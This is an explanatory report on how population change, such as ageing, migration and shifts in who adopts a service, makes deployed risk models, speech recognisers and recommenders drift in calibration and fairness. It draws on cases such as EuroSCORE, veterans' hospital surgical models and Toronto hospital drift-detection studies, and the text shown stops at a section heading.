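# Should deployed AI systems track demographic change in the people they serve?

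## How can an AI system depend on who it serves?

An AI system that estimates risks, ranks items or recognises speech depends on assumptions about the people it will serve. Developers fit it to records of an earlier population and choose its settings, such as the level of risk that triggers an alarm, to suit that population. The population then changes as people age, move, or start using a service they used to ignore. The system can become less accurate or less fair even if nobody changes it, so its operator has to decide whether and how to respond.

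EuroSCORE is a formula that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The average age of patients also rose.

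Ageing explains only part of the error. The formula counts age as a risk, so older patients raise the average prediction, which is correct if their risk really is higher. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* (Jones, Loubani and colleagues, 2021) covers operations in the two countries from 2002 to 2016, when the share of patients aged 80 and over rose from 4.1% to 10.8%. Within that age group, the mean predicted risk barely moved, from 14.2% to 15.0%, but the death rate halved, from 8.9% to 4.4%, so the formula went from overstating their risk by a factor of about 1.6 to a factor of about 3.4. Surgery on people of a given age had become safer, which an operator who tracked only patients' ages would have missed. The improvement probably came from better anaesthesia and aftercare, and perhaps also from patients being fitter for their age.

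The bodies that audit British heart surgery responded by repeatedly recalibrating the score, which corrected its predicted risks without rebuilding it. Researchers also built a successor, EuroSCORE II, from 22,381 newer patients, according to the review *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*. "Tracking" a population can mean monitoring, which is keeping a record of who the system serves and how well it serves them, or adapting the system as that population changes. Either can happen without the other. A hospital may monitor its patients closely and decide to leave a model alone, while a system that refits itself every month on the latest cases can adapt without anyone monitoring its patients or its performance.

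EuroSCORE is a simple statistical formula, but machine learning models can have the same problem. Van Calster and colleagues also describe work by Davis and colleagues, who used 2003 data from United States veterans' hospitals to build several models of acute kidney injury, including random forests and neural networks. Every model increasingly overestimated the risk in the years to 2012, as the rate of injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% and the patients aged.

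### How a served population changes

A system's served population is the people whose cases it handles in a given period. Its intended population is everyone it is meant to serve, including people who do not or cannot use it. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, argue that a model can be called valid only for a particular population and setting. Developers often don't state that population. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* cites a review in which 23 of 50 studies did not describe the intended population.

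An ageing population can affect speech recognition as well as disease rates. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) found that Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, transcribed older adults with dementia less accurately, and an ageing population includes more of these speakers. But age alone is a poor guide to accuracy. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies consistently find speech recognisers work less well for children, but that results for older adults are mixed.

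Migration can change the voices, languages and illnesses that a system has to handle. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that detects early signs of Alzheimer's disease from speech and was trained on native English speakers in one region. When it is used across the whole country, it flags healthy people with unfamiliar accents as impaired. Migration into the original region would cause the same problem even if the model were never used elsewhere.

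Moving a model to a new catchment area changes the patients it serves at once, whereas ageing changes them over decades. Sperrin and colleagues give the example of a London hospital that adopts a model from a hospital in Manchester, where the patients are different. The model can perform much worse after such a move. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in their *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, cite a model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes by Norgeot and colleagues. Its ability to tell cases from non-cases dropped from 0.91 at a university hospital to 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

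The population a consumer service serves usually changes as more people adopt it. Among ChatGPT users with typically masculine or feminine names, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by June 2026, people who mainly use a language other than English made up over half of active users. In France and Czechia, the over-35s' share of messages rose by more than ten percentage points in a year, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Names and self-reported ages are rough proxies, but it is hard to attribute changes this large to the proxies alone.

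The population a system serves may not come to resemble the one it was intended to serve. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how users who receive no recommendations leave a platform, so its population can become biased even if it was representative at the start. An operator who adapts the system only to the remaining users may then be fitting it to a population shaped by its past failures.

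### Settings that assume a public

Predicted risks are the setting that most obviously depends on the population, and EuroSCORE is the medical example. Another is the decision threshold, the predicted risk above which a system acts, which public services often fix by policy. National guidelines on referring patients with suspected cancer use a threshold of 3%. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* objects that one inflexible figure does not account for how cancers differ in the cost of investigating them, the capacity to do so and the harm of delay. A welfare agency that screens applications makes a similar choice when it decides how suspicious a claim must look before an official investigates.

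A recommendation system's rankings depend on whose behaviour it has learned from. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) tested what happens when developers balance the data used to adapt a language model for recommendation. It measured quality by how often a suitable item appeared among the top ten. Balancing by age largely preserved quality and narrowed the gap between age groups. Balancing by gender lowered overall quality and widened the gap between the gender groups from 0.45 to 1.21 percentage points, so equal numbers in the training data evidently don't guarantee equal service.

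A voice assistant needs a threshold for how sure it must be that someone has finished speaking, and the right threshold depends on how its users talk. Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, examined an Apple system whose developers had set the default threshold so that it cut off 3% of utterances from the general population. Among 41 people with a moderate or severe stutter, it cut off 23.8% on average. A higher threshold reduced that to 2.5% but raised the median wait after the end of speech from 0.45 to 2.19 seconds, and everyone would wait longer if it were applied to all users.

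Fairness constraints, which limit how much worse a system may treat one group than another, can also depend on the population.

### What shifts, and what stays the same

Let X stand for what the system observes about a case, Y for the outcome it predicts (1 if present, 0 if absent), and P for how often things occur. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it now receives, written P_old(X, Y) ≠ P_new(X, Y). Two special cases matter most for demographic change.

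In mixture shift, only each group's share of the served population changes. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, write the population as a weighted sum of groups, P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …, in which the weights w change and each group's distribution stays the same.

In label shift, the share of cases where the outcome is present, called prevalence or P(Y), changes while P(X | Y) stays fixed. In a bad influenza winter, more people have influenza, but those who have it cough and run fevers as often as before. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that a fixed P(X | Y) does not imply a fixed P(Y | X), so the risk for an individual with the same symptoms can still change. A cough is more likely to be caused by influenza in January than in June.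 A model trained on data from June will therefore understate the risk in January, and its operator may need to estimate the new prevalence before outcomes are known.

The heart surgery case fits neither description because outcomes changed for patients with the same features. This is a change in P(Y | X), which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists separately as concept shift. Real populations rarely show only one kind of shift. As a district ages, its mix of groups changes, prevalence usually changes too, and the standard of care often changes over the same period.

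A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies, or P(Y = 1 | predicted risk = r) = r. If a calibrated model predicts a 30% risk of cancer for each of 100 women, about 30 of them should turn out to have it. A model can be calibrated overall because its errors for different groups cancel out. Suppose a model predicts 10% for everyone in two groups of equal size, whose true rates are 8% and 12%. It is calibrated overall, but if the second group grows to four-fifths of the population, the observed rate rises to 11.2% and the model's predictions become too low on average, even though neither group's rate has changed.

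### The arithmetic of the group mix

Overall error is the sum of each group's share multiplied by that group's error:

overall error = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

Sperrin and colleagues recommend this kind of reweighting to estimate how a model would perform in a population with a different make-up. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% for one group and 15% for another. When the second group makes up 10% of cases, overall error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6%. When it makes up 40%, overall error is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%. Overall error rises by half, although the error rate within each group stays the same.

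The same step changes some measures of fairness. A fairness gap is the difference between two groups on a stated performance measure, and here it stays at ten percentage points. Herron and colleagues explain that many studies of speech recognition instead report a group's error relative to the overall error, a ratio that changes with the group mix.

| | Second group is 10% of cases | Second group is 40% of cases |
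|---|---|---|
| Overall error | 6% | 9% |
| Gap between the groups | 10 points | 10 points |
| Second group's error relative to overall error | 150% higher | 67% higher |

Under a constraint on the relative figure, fairness would appear to improve greatly, even though nobody would have received better service. Fairness drift, a change in a fairness gap after deployment, differs because the groups' errors themselves move further apart or closer together.

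Averages can also hide poor performance for small groups. About 1% of people stutter. If the Apple default cut off 23.8% of what all of them said and 3% of what everyone else said, the overall rate would be only 3.2%. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, a model that learned from data in which two majority groups supplied 90% of cases averaged about 66% accuracy across four groups, but only about 31% for the worst-served group.

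### Errors, costs and the threshold

Once a system acts on its predictions, the operator needs to know which errors it makes. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. The false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases, which depends directly on prevalence. If 200 of 1,000 people are ill, a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% flags 160 ill people and 80 healthy ones, for a positive predictive value of 67%. If only 50 are ill, it flags 40 ill people and 95 healthy ones, and the value drops to 30%. Under label shift, an unchanged model's sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same, but its positive predictive value changes.

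Where should the threshold lie? Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, each counted as the extra harm compared with the correct decision. For a person whose risk is p, acting carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the action is needless with probability 1 − p. Holding back carries an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when p × C_FN is at least (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to p ≥ t, where

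t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the predicted risks are calibrated, each person's risk p already reflects how common the outcome is among people like them, and the threshold depends only on how harmful false positives and false negatives are. A rise in prevalence will put more people above the threshold, but is not by itself a reason to change it.

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works this through for a model of ovarian cancer. It estimates that 95% of patients die or suffer severe harm if their cancer is missed, compared with 15% if it is detected and 5% if they have needless surgery. Missing a cancer therefore harms 80 more patients in every 100 than detecting it, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. At that threshold, the model detected 98% of cancers and flagged 39% of benign tumours. At 50%, it would have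 detected 76% of cancers and flagged 10% of benign tumours.

The formula can give the wrong threshold when predictions are poorly calibrated. In the same dataset, a threshold of 31% produced the fewest total errors, whereas the formula gives 50% when false positives and false negatives are treated as equally serious. The published figures imply that roughly six in ten of the patients with predicted risks between 31% and 50% had cancer, so the predictions in that range were too low. As Wynants and colleagues acknowledge, when calibration fails like this, the choice of threshold also depends on prevalence, sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate).

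A system can also depend on the population through its alert threshold. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes clinical teams who compare the number of alerts, the positive predictive value and the sensitivity at several thresholds, and who may aim for two or three alerts per true case. That target is equivalent to a positive predictive value of one-half or one-third, so a threshold chosen to meet it holds only for the population in which the team chose it.

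The cost-based threshold avoids this dependence, but somebody has to decide how bad each kind of error is, and no dataset of patients and outcomes contains that judgement. Data can show how often needless surgery causes a serious complication, but not how many such operations one detected cancer is worth. A referral threshold of 3% implies that missing a cancer is about 32 times as bad as an unneeded referral, even if nobody has defended that ratio. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors and patients tend to value outcomes differently. They also note that false positives do more harm when waiting lists are long, because they delay people who need care. This is one reason an operator might still consider moving a threshold as a population grows. Expert bodies also differ. In 2013 the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology lowered the risk at which they recommended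 preventive treatment for cardiovascular disease, and the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force later raised it.

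## Do models become less accurate or less fair as the population changes?

Most risk models that researchers have followed for years lost accuracy, mainly because their predicted risks stopped matching the observed rates. Researchers call this loss "drift". Changes in fairness are less predictable. In a study of 1.7 million operations, some gaps between groups widened, some narrowed and some hardly changed. Changes in the patients explain nearly all of the drift in some cases, but in others they explain little of it and changes in care matter more.

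### How much of the drift comes from the patients

EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after cardiac surgery, is an early and well-documented case of a model becoming less accurate. *Dynamic Trends in Cardiac Surgery* reports that the ratio of observed to predicted deaths fell from 0.76 to 0.37 between 2001 and 2011. Patients' mean age rose from 64.6 to 67.2 years, and the share of operations that were coronary bypass alone fell from 67.5% to 51.2%. EuroSCORE's discrimination, or ability to rank high-risk patients above low-risk ones, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

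The change in the patients cannot explain this drift, because it would have had the opposite effect. If the early ratio had held, nearly 6% of patients would have died at the end of the period, about twice as many as did. The effects of patients and care are hard to separate completely, though. Van Calster and colleagues relay a suggestion that surgeons became more willing to operate as care improved. If so, better care also helped change who the patients were.

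The newer score, EuroSCORE II, also overestimated risk. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023) tested it on 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019 and found that the ratio of observed to predicted deaths ranged from 0.50 to 0.95 across three-month periods. Some changes in the patients over that time suggest higher risk and others lower risk. Planned operations fell from 75% to 54% of the total, but the share of patients with little or no heart failure rose from 27% to 33%.

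*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) compared seven models over nine years in United States veterans' hospitals. Overprediction grew in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. It closely followed the falling rate of kidney injury, while the differences between models coincided with changes in how strongly each predictor was linked to injury. Ageing is unlikely to explain the overprediction, because the patients were getting older and more of them had diabetes, which would normally raise the rate. Either better prevention or a change in testing or recording could have produced the fall in the rate.

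Changes in the case mix seem to have mattered more for deaths within 30 days of admission to veterans' hospitals, which *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) also modelled. These changes contributed to the loss of calibration, and they affected random forests and neural networks less than ordinary regression. Neither study shows precisely how much of the drift came from changes in patients and how much from changes in care.

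Sepsis alerts rose within weeks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial system that alerts staff when a patient's score passes a threshold. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts about three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

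Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many healthier patients were missing. Their absence can raise the share of patients with alerts, but not the number of alerts. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, adding them back would give 953 alerts among 6,634 patients, or 14%. The cancellations therefore account for at most about 45% of the rise in the share. The rest probably reflects how ill the remaining patients were, many of them with a new disease. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and the extra alerts may have been correct, although people often cite this episode as a failure of the model.

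At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, by contrast, a change in the population served explains almost all of one model's apparent decline. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) reports on a model that predicts suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the hospital began to run the model on a much broader population, and the number rose to 136, though it was only 22 among patients of the original kind. Positive predictive value, the inverse of this number, therefore fell from about 5% to 0.7%, even though the model worked nearly as well as before for the kind of patients it originally served.

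Some models remain fairly stable. A readmission model at the same hospital showed no clear trend in average calibration for two and a half years, and only a possible decline in the last year of the study, which ended in March 2022. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) reports similar stability at two German hospitals for models of delirium, sepsis and kidney injury. Discrimination did not change significantly from year to year, and alerts did not surge during the pandemic. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but not enough to alter the estimated benefit of acting on the predictions. The corresponding author works for Dedalus, a health-software company, and the team was testing its own models.

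Recent evidence from models in routine use also suggests that demographic change matters much less than other causes of decline. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) tracked the calibration slope of four systems at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. The slope is 1 when predicted risks are spread as widely as they should be, and lower when they are too extreme. It started close to 1 in every system and later fell to between 0.69 and 0.89. Changes in patient demographics were only weakly associated with this decline, and the confidence interval included zero for all four systems. Missing input data had a much stronger association, and so did late-arriving data in three of the four systems.

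However, a population ages little in two years. In one of Kopanitsa's systems, the prevalence of the outcome stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, so there was little change in the patients to detect. The results are associations, and none concerns a particular demographic group. They are good evidence that an operator should check the data feed before attributing a problem to population change, but we can infer little from them about the effects of a decade of migration or ageing.

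### Ten years of operations in veterans' hospitals

Fairness drift does not show up in overall performance figures. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked at the groups separately, using 1,739,666 surgical cases at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2013 and 2023. They trained three random forests, which average the results of many decision trees, on data from 2013. The models predicted death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. Their inputs were based on those of a risk calculator that American surgeons use when discussing an operation with a patient, and excluded race and ethnicity.

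The researchers then measured the performance of two versions of each model every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They left one version untouched. For the other, an automatic monitor tracked calibration across the whole patient population and recalibrated the model when calibration got worse. It recalibrated the mortality model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times. The monitor did not check any group separately, and most hospitals maintain their models the same way.

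Women's share of cases rose from 7.6% to 11.5% over the study. The readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%, while the death rate stayed near 1% and the pneumonia rate near 2%.

Accuracy, the share of patients whom a model classified correctly, already differed by sex in the 2013 test data. It was higher for women than for men by 12.5 percentage points for mortality, 9.6 for readmission and 9.0 for pneumonia. Higher accuracy is a limited advantage here, because when few patients have a complication, accuracy mostly reflects how many of the others a model correctly leaves unflagged. Among patients who did have the complication, the share flagged was lower for women than for men by 13.8 points in the readmission model and 17.9 points in the pneumonia model. Women had fewer complications, and using a single threshold for everyone tends to produce such gaps when rates differ. The gaps by race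 were smaller. Accuracy was 2.0 points higher for Black than for White patients in the mortality model and 1.3 points higher in the pneumonia model, with no clear difference for readmission.

Based on these starting figures, the change in group mix can explain little of the change in accuracy. Since the readmission model was more accurate for women, their growing share of cases should by itself have raised its overall accuracy by about 0.4 points (3.9% of the 9.6-point gap). But accuracy fell in all three models, so the deterioration must have happened within the groups.

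| Gap | Untouched model | Model with updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission: accuracy by race | Stable | Stable |
| Pneumonia: accuracy by race | Widened | Still widened, though accuracy improved for both groups |
| Mortality: accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened less |
| Readmission: accuracy by sex | Widened | Returned almost to its starting size |
| Pneumonia: accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened about as much |
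| Pneumonia: calibration by sex | Narrowed | Stable, and wider than in the untouched model in later years |

The clearest change by race was in the pneumonia model, whose accuracy fell for both groups but faster for Black patients. The model had started out slightly more accurate for Black patients, so the faster decline presumably closed that gap before making the model less accurate for them than for the other group. Calibration gaps by race were generally stable in all three models, except for a rise in 2023 for pneumonia and readmission.

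The gap in accuracy between women and men grew in all three models when they were not updated. The models were already more accurate for women, so accuracy probably fell further for men. Updating removed nearly all of the increase for readmission and part of it for mortality. According to the paper's discussion, updating also brought some improvement for pneumonia, but the statistical test found no effect.

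The pneumonia model also shows how two measures of fairness can disagree. While its accuracy gap by sex was widening, its calibration gap was narrowing, but only because calibration got worse for men and stayed the same for women. Updating the model then improved calibration for men more than for women, which left a larger gap than not updating would have. Davis and colleagues suggest that this is because men outnumber women by about ten to one in the data, so an update fitted to all patients is fitted mostly to men. An operator who rejected every update that widened a gap would have rejected this one, even though it improved calibration for both sexes. The same kind of disagreement between measures is behind the conclusion that no single metric is enough to judge whether a clinical model is fair, which HealthManagement.org reports in *fairness gaps persist in clinical ai metrics*, its account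 of a 2026 review in *The Lancet Digital Health*.

Updating also had a drawback for patients as a whole. It restored the readmission model's accuracy and calibration, but sensitivity fell below its 2013 level, while the sensitivity of the model that was not updated rose. This is probably because readmissions became rarer. A model that overestimates risk puts more people over the fixed 8.8% threshold, so it flags more of those who will be readmitted, but also more who won't. Recalibration lowers the predicted risks, so fewer people in both groups exceed the threshold. For mortality and pneumonia, updating stabilised calibration but did not restore accuracy.

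Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they partly compensated by using a stricter significance level of 1%. There were 158,677 cases involving women, but the estimates become very uncertain once these are divided by quarter and outcome. Even in the full 2013 test set, the gap in sensitivity between women and men for mortality could have been anywhere from 22 points against women to 22 points in their favour. The researchers compared only Black and White patients, because other groups were too small, and did not compare age groups. They measured predictions, not what happened to patients as a result. The study is strong evidence that gaps can change after deployment and that an update can move them in either direction, but weak evidence about which way they will move in another hospital.

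### Why a gap can move when the model has not

The explanation starts with simple counting. Let p be the prevalence in a group, TPR the true-positive rate (another name for sensitivity), FPR the false-positive rate and PPV the positive predictive value. As a share of the whole group, correctly flagged people make up p × TPR, and wrongly flagged people make up (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of wrong to correct flags is therefore

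(1 − PPV) / PPV = (1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR),

which rearranges to

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

Suppose half of the people a model flags are true cases (a PPV of 0.5) and it flags 70% of all true cases (a TPR of 0.7). In a group of 1,000 people with a prevalence of 10%, it flags 70 of the 100 true cases and 70 of the 900 other people, a false-positive rate (FPR) of about 7.8%. At a prevalence of 20%, it flags 140 of the 200 true cases and 140 of the 800 other people, an FPR of 17.5%. Two groups with different prevalence cannot have the same PPV, TPR and FPR unless the model makes no false positives or finds no true cases.

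Now suppose both groups start with a prevalence of 10% and are equal on all three measures. The second group then ages and its prevalence doubles, but nothing else changes. This is label shift within one group, so TPR and FPR stay the same. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) proves that if a model's error rates are equal across groups before this kind of shift, they stay equal after it. But in the second group, PPV rises from 50% to 69%, and the share of members flagged rises from 14% to about 20%. A new gap between the groups therefore appears if fairness is measured by PPV or by the share of people flagged, but not if it is measured by error rates.

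Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful model with equal flagging rates at one set of prevalences will generally lose that equality when prevalence changes in either group, unless the changes in the two groups offset each other exactly. An operator who has promised equal flagging rates should therefore expect to adjust the model. One who has promised equal error rates may not need to if only prevalence has changed.

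Something besides prevalence must also have changed in the veterans' hospitals, because specificity drifted for both men and women in all three models, and a change in prevalence alone would not have affected it. A rise in recorded illness may explain this. Between 2013 and the later years, recorded kidney failure rose from 11.5% to 14.6% of cases, heart failure from 9.9% to 12.3%, and high blood pressure with complications from 5.9% to 10.5%. If more patients have these diagnoses but no more of them die or return to hospital, the model will rate more people who will be fine as high-risk. A gap between men and women would open if this happened more among men. The patients may really have been sicker, with better care offsetting it, or doctors may have recorded the same conditions more thoroughly. Davis and colleagues did not try to separate these causes.

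A well-built model can also have a performance gap between groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) points out that even models that predict as well as possible for every group do not generally perform equally across groups. If the outcome becomes harder to predict in one group, because its members' health has become more varied or their records less informative, the gap will widen even for the best possible model.

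### Other measurements by group

Few researchers have measured fairness repeatedly over time. *KAISEN* (2026) presents a method for auditing clinical risk models. It notes that most audits examine a model at only one point in time, and describes its own attempt at continuous monitoring as an initial probe.

Age deserves more attention than it has had, because many populations are ageing. CHARTwatch is an early-warning model that predicts death in hospital or transfer to intensive care. HealthManagement.org reports in *equity signals from a deployed early warning model* that, before deployment, the model's specificity was lower among the oldest patients, while its sensitivity was broadly similar across groups. These are baseline figures, so they are not evidence of drift. But if this gap persists and a ward's patients become older on average, a larger share of those who do not deteriorate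 will trigger false alarms, even if the model's performance at each age stays the same.

Outside medicine, the evidence is thinner. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tracked a credit model over several test years and found small, fluctuating gaps by race. The gaps ranged from about 1 to 3 percentage points in the share of people with a positive prediction and from about 1 to 8 points in true-positive rates. They changed most in 2020 and 2021, but the researchers had simulated a recession for that period, so the result shows how such a model can react rather than what borrowers experienced.

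The gap in a model's performance between two groups can reverse in later data. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Childhood Stunting in Bangladesh* (2026) tested models that predict stunting, which means being too short for one's age, on national surveys from 2018 and 2022 that were not used to develop them. The performance gap between girls and boys was smaller in these surveys than in the development data. The gap between urban and rural children reversed, with the models performing better for rural children in both surveys.

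The study compared groups by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of stunted children and the share of other children that a model classifies correctly. For one model, TabPFN, the published shares give a balanced accuracy across all children of 64.9% in 2018 and 64.4% in 2022. It changed little because a rise in the share of other children classified correctly, from 73.5% to 75.7%, largely offset a fall in the share of stunted children identified, from 56.2% to 53.1%. A nutrition programme that relied on TabPFN would have missed a larger share of stunted children in 2022 than in 2018.

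## How can an operator detect that the population has changed?

An operator can look for change in demographic records, in the data that enters and leaves the model, and in the model's performance once outcomes arrive. Counting patients by age or sex can reveal a change in the mix of patients within weeks, but it cannot show whether the model now serves anyone worse. Outcomes can show that, but they come late, and a small group may take years to produce enough of them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

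### Demographic records

The simplest check is to count the people served in each group and compare the shares with those in the development data. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) recommends that a hospital committee monitor patient demographics wherever it runs a model, and that clinicians report patients unlike those they normally see, such as visitors from another country. An operator can also anticipate some changes without statistics. When an urban hospital takes over rural practices, for example, the committee knows that new patients are coming and can first run the model on them without showing its predictions to staff.

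Counts of the people in each group show a population change quickly. Suppose a group makes up 5% of a hospital's 1,000 patients a month and grows to 7%. The monthly count rises from about 50 to about 70. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 7 (the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9), so the growth stands out after a single month.

An operator can count only what somebody records. Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, does not collect race or ethnicity, and elsewhere the law may limit access to such records. Counts also miss changes within a group. For example, EuroSCORE increasingly overstated older patients' risk because surgery had become safer.

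### Model inputs and outputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of cases could plausibly have come from the same population, so it can look for change without demographic labels or outcomes. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) applies such a test to 239,235 chest X-rays that Trillium took between 2016 and 2020. The paper's model predicts 14 conditions.

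1. Draw a reference sample of X-rays from an earlier period and a second sample from a recent one.
2. Turn each X-ray into a list of numbers. The researchers used 512 numbers from a neural network that compresses images, the model's own 14 predictions, or both together.
3. Measure the distance between the samples. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, is the average similarity between cases within the reference sample, plus the average similarity within the recent sample, minus twice the average similarity across the two. If both samples come from one population, cases resemble those in the other sample as much as those in their own, and the result is close to zero.
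4. Pool the cases, shuffle them into two random samples and measure the distance again, many times over.
5. Count how often a shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one. If this share, the p-value, is below 5%, raise an alarm.

The researchers then changed the recent sample artificially. A "5% increase" in a group means they drew 5% of the sample from that group alone and the rest as before. With 4,000 images in each sample, the test that combined images and predictions detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18–35. For patients over 65, it detected a change only when the increase reached 30%.

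Part of this difference comes from the definition. Young adults were only 6% of patients, so a 5% increase nearly doubled their share, to about 11%. Patients over 65 were already 62%, and a 30% increase raised their share to about 73%. Even so, the test detected the younger group's growth after a rise of 5 percentage points but needed a rise of 11 points for the older group. Kore and colleagues could not explain why. They call the difference a hint of inequity, since an operator who relied on the test would learn of some groups' growth much later than others'.

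Sample size mattered as much. With 4,000 images, the test detected a rise in the share of men only when the increase was 40%, and with 500 it never detected one. A large radiology provider takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months. Counting the men in patient records would have been far more sensitive. If half the patients were men at first, a 40% increase takes their share to 70%, which is obvious from 500 records.

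The image test is more useful for changes that nobody thought to count. It detected the arrival of COVID-19, with some delay, while the model's discrimination stayed almost level. Discrimination also barely moved in most of the artificial shifts, and changing the mix of hospital sites changed the overall performance scores by less than 3%. Scores for individual conditions moved more, but they were noisy.

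A simpler signal is the number of alerts. In the health systems Wong and colleagues studied, the share of patients with sepsis alerts had been steady for weeks, then began to climb in the week after each system's first COVID-19 case. An operator who plotted that share would have seen the change almost at once, but could not have told from the plot whether the extra alerts were correct.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

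In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their model predicts each day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. They applied a maximum mean discrepancy test to the model's outputs alone. Those outputs can also be used to estimate a new prevalence. To learn which changes the test could detect, they split the records by age, sex, source of admission and hospital, and compared the groups.

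The test found shifts for patients from nursing homes or acute-care institutions and for age groups under 65, with larger shifts in younger groups. It found none by sex. This isn't necessarily a flaw in the test, because the model performed about equally well for men and women, and a change in their shares that doesn't affect its predictions may not matter for its performance. An operator who wants to detect such a change for other reasons has to count the men and women directly.

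Models built at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but transfer in the other direction did not work well. For patients aged 65 and over, moving a model from community to academic hospitals lowered discrimination by 0.05. For younger patients, it raised discrimination by 0.07 but lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, which puts more weight on the rare deaths, by 0.26. The researchers suggest that the community hospitals' larger number of nursing-home patients and differences between city and suburb may explain these results. A successful transfer in one direction is therefore weak evidence about the other. Training on all seven hospitals raised discrimination by 0.04 at both types, although results at the academic hospitals steadily worsened as more community data was added.

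The test's result also depended on the period compared. It detected no shift over the pandemic as a whole, but with a rolling 14-day window it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave. It detected no shift when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive troponin test, which checks the blood for heart damage, but it did when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests. With those changes, the model's discrimination for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

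In a simulation from March 2019 to August 2020, Subasri and colleagues then used the alarm to decide when to retrain the model, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best settings were a p-value below 1%, a test on 1,000 hospital stays, an update every 120 days and training data from the previous 60 days, which allowed for outcomes that arrive late. Longer training made the model lose older patterns and fit the recent data too closely.

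The paper reports that updating the model during the pandemic raised discrimination by 0.44 compared with leaving it alone. This is hard to believe because a perfect score is 1, so the old model could have scored at most 0.56, yet it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the disease groups that the paper describes. The figure may be in percentage points, which would make the gain tiny. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best settings on the same 18 months in which they measured the gain, which would inflate it. The study is reasonable evidence that an alarm can help to time an update, but not that the benefit is large.

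### Running totals for slow change

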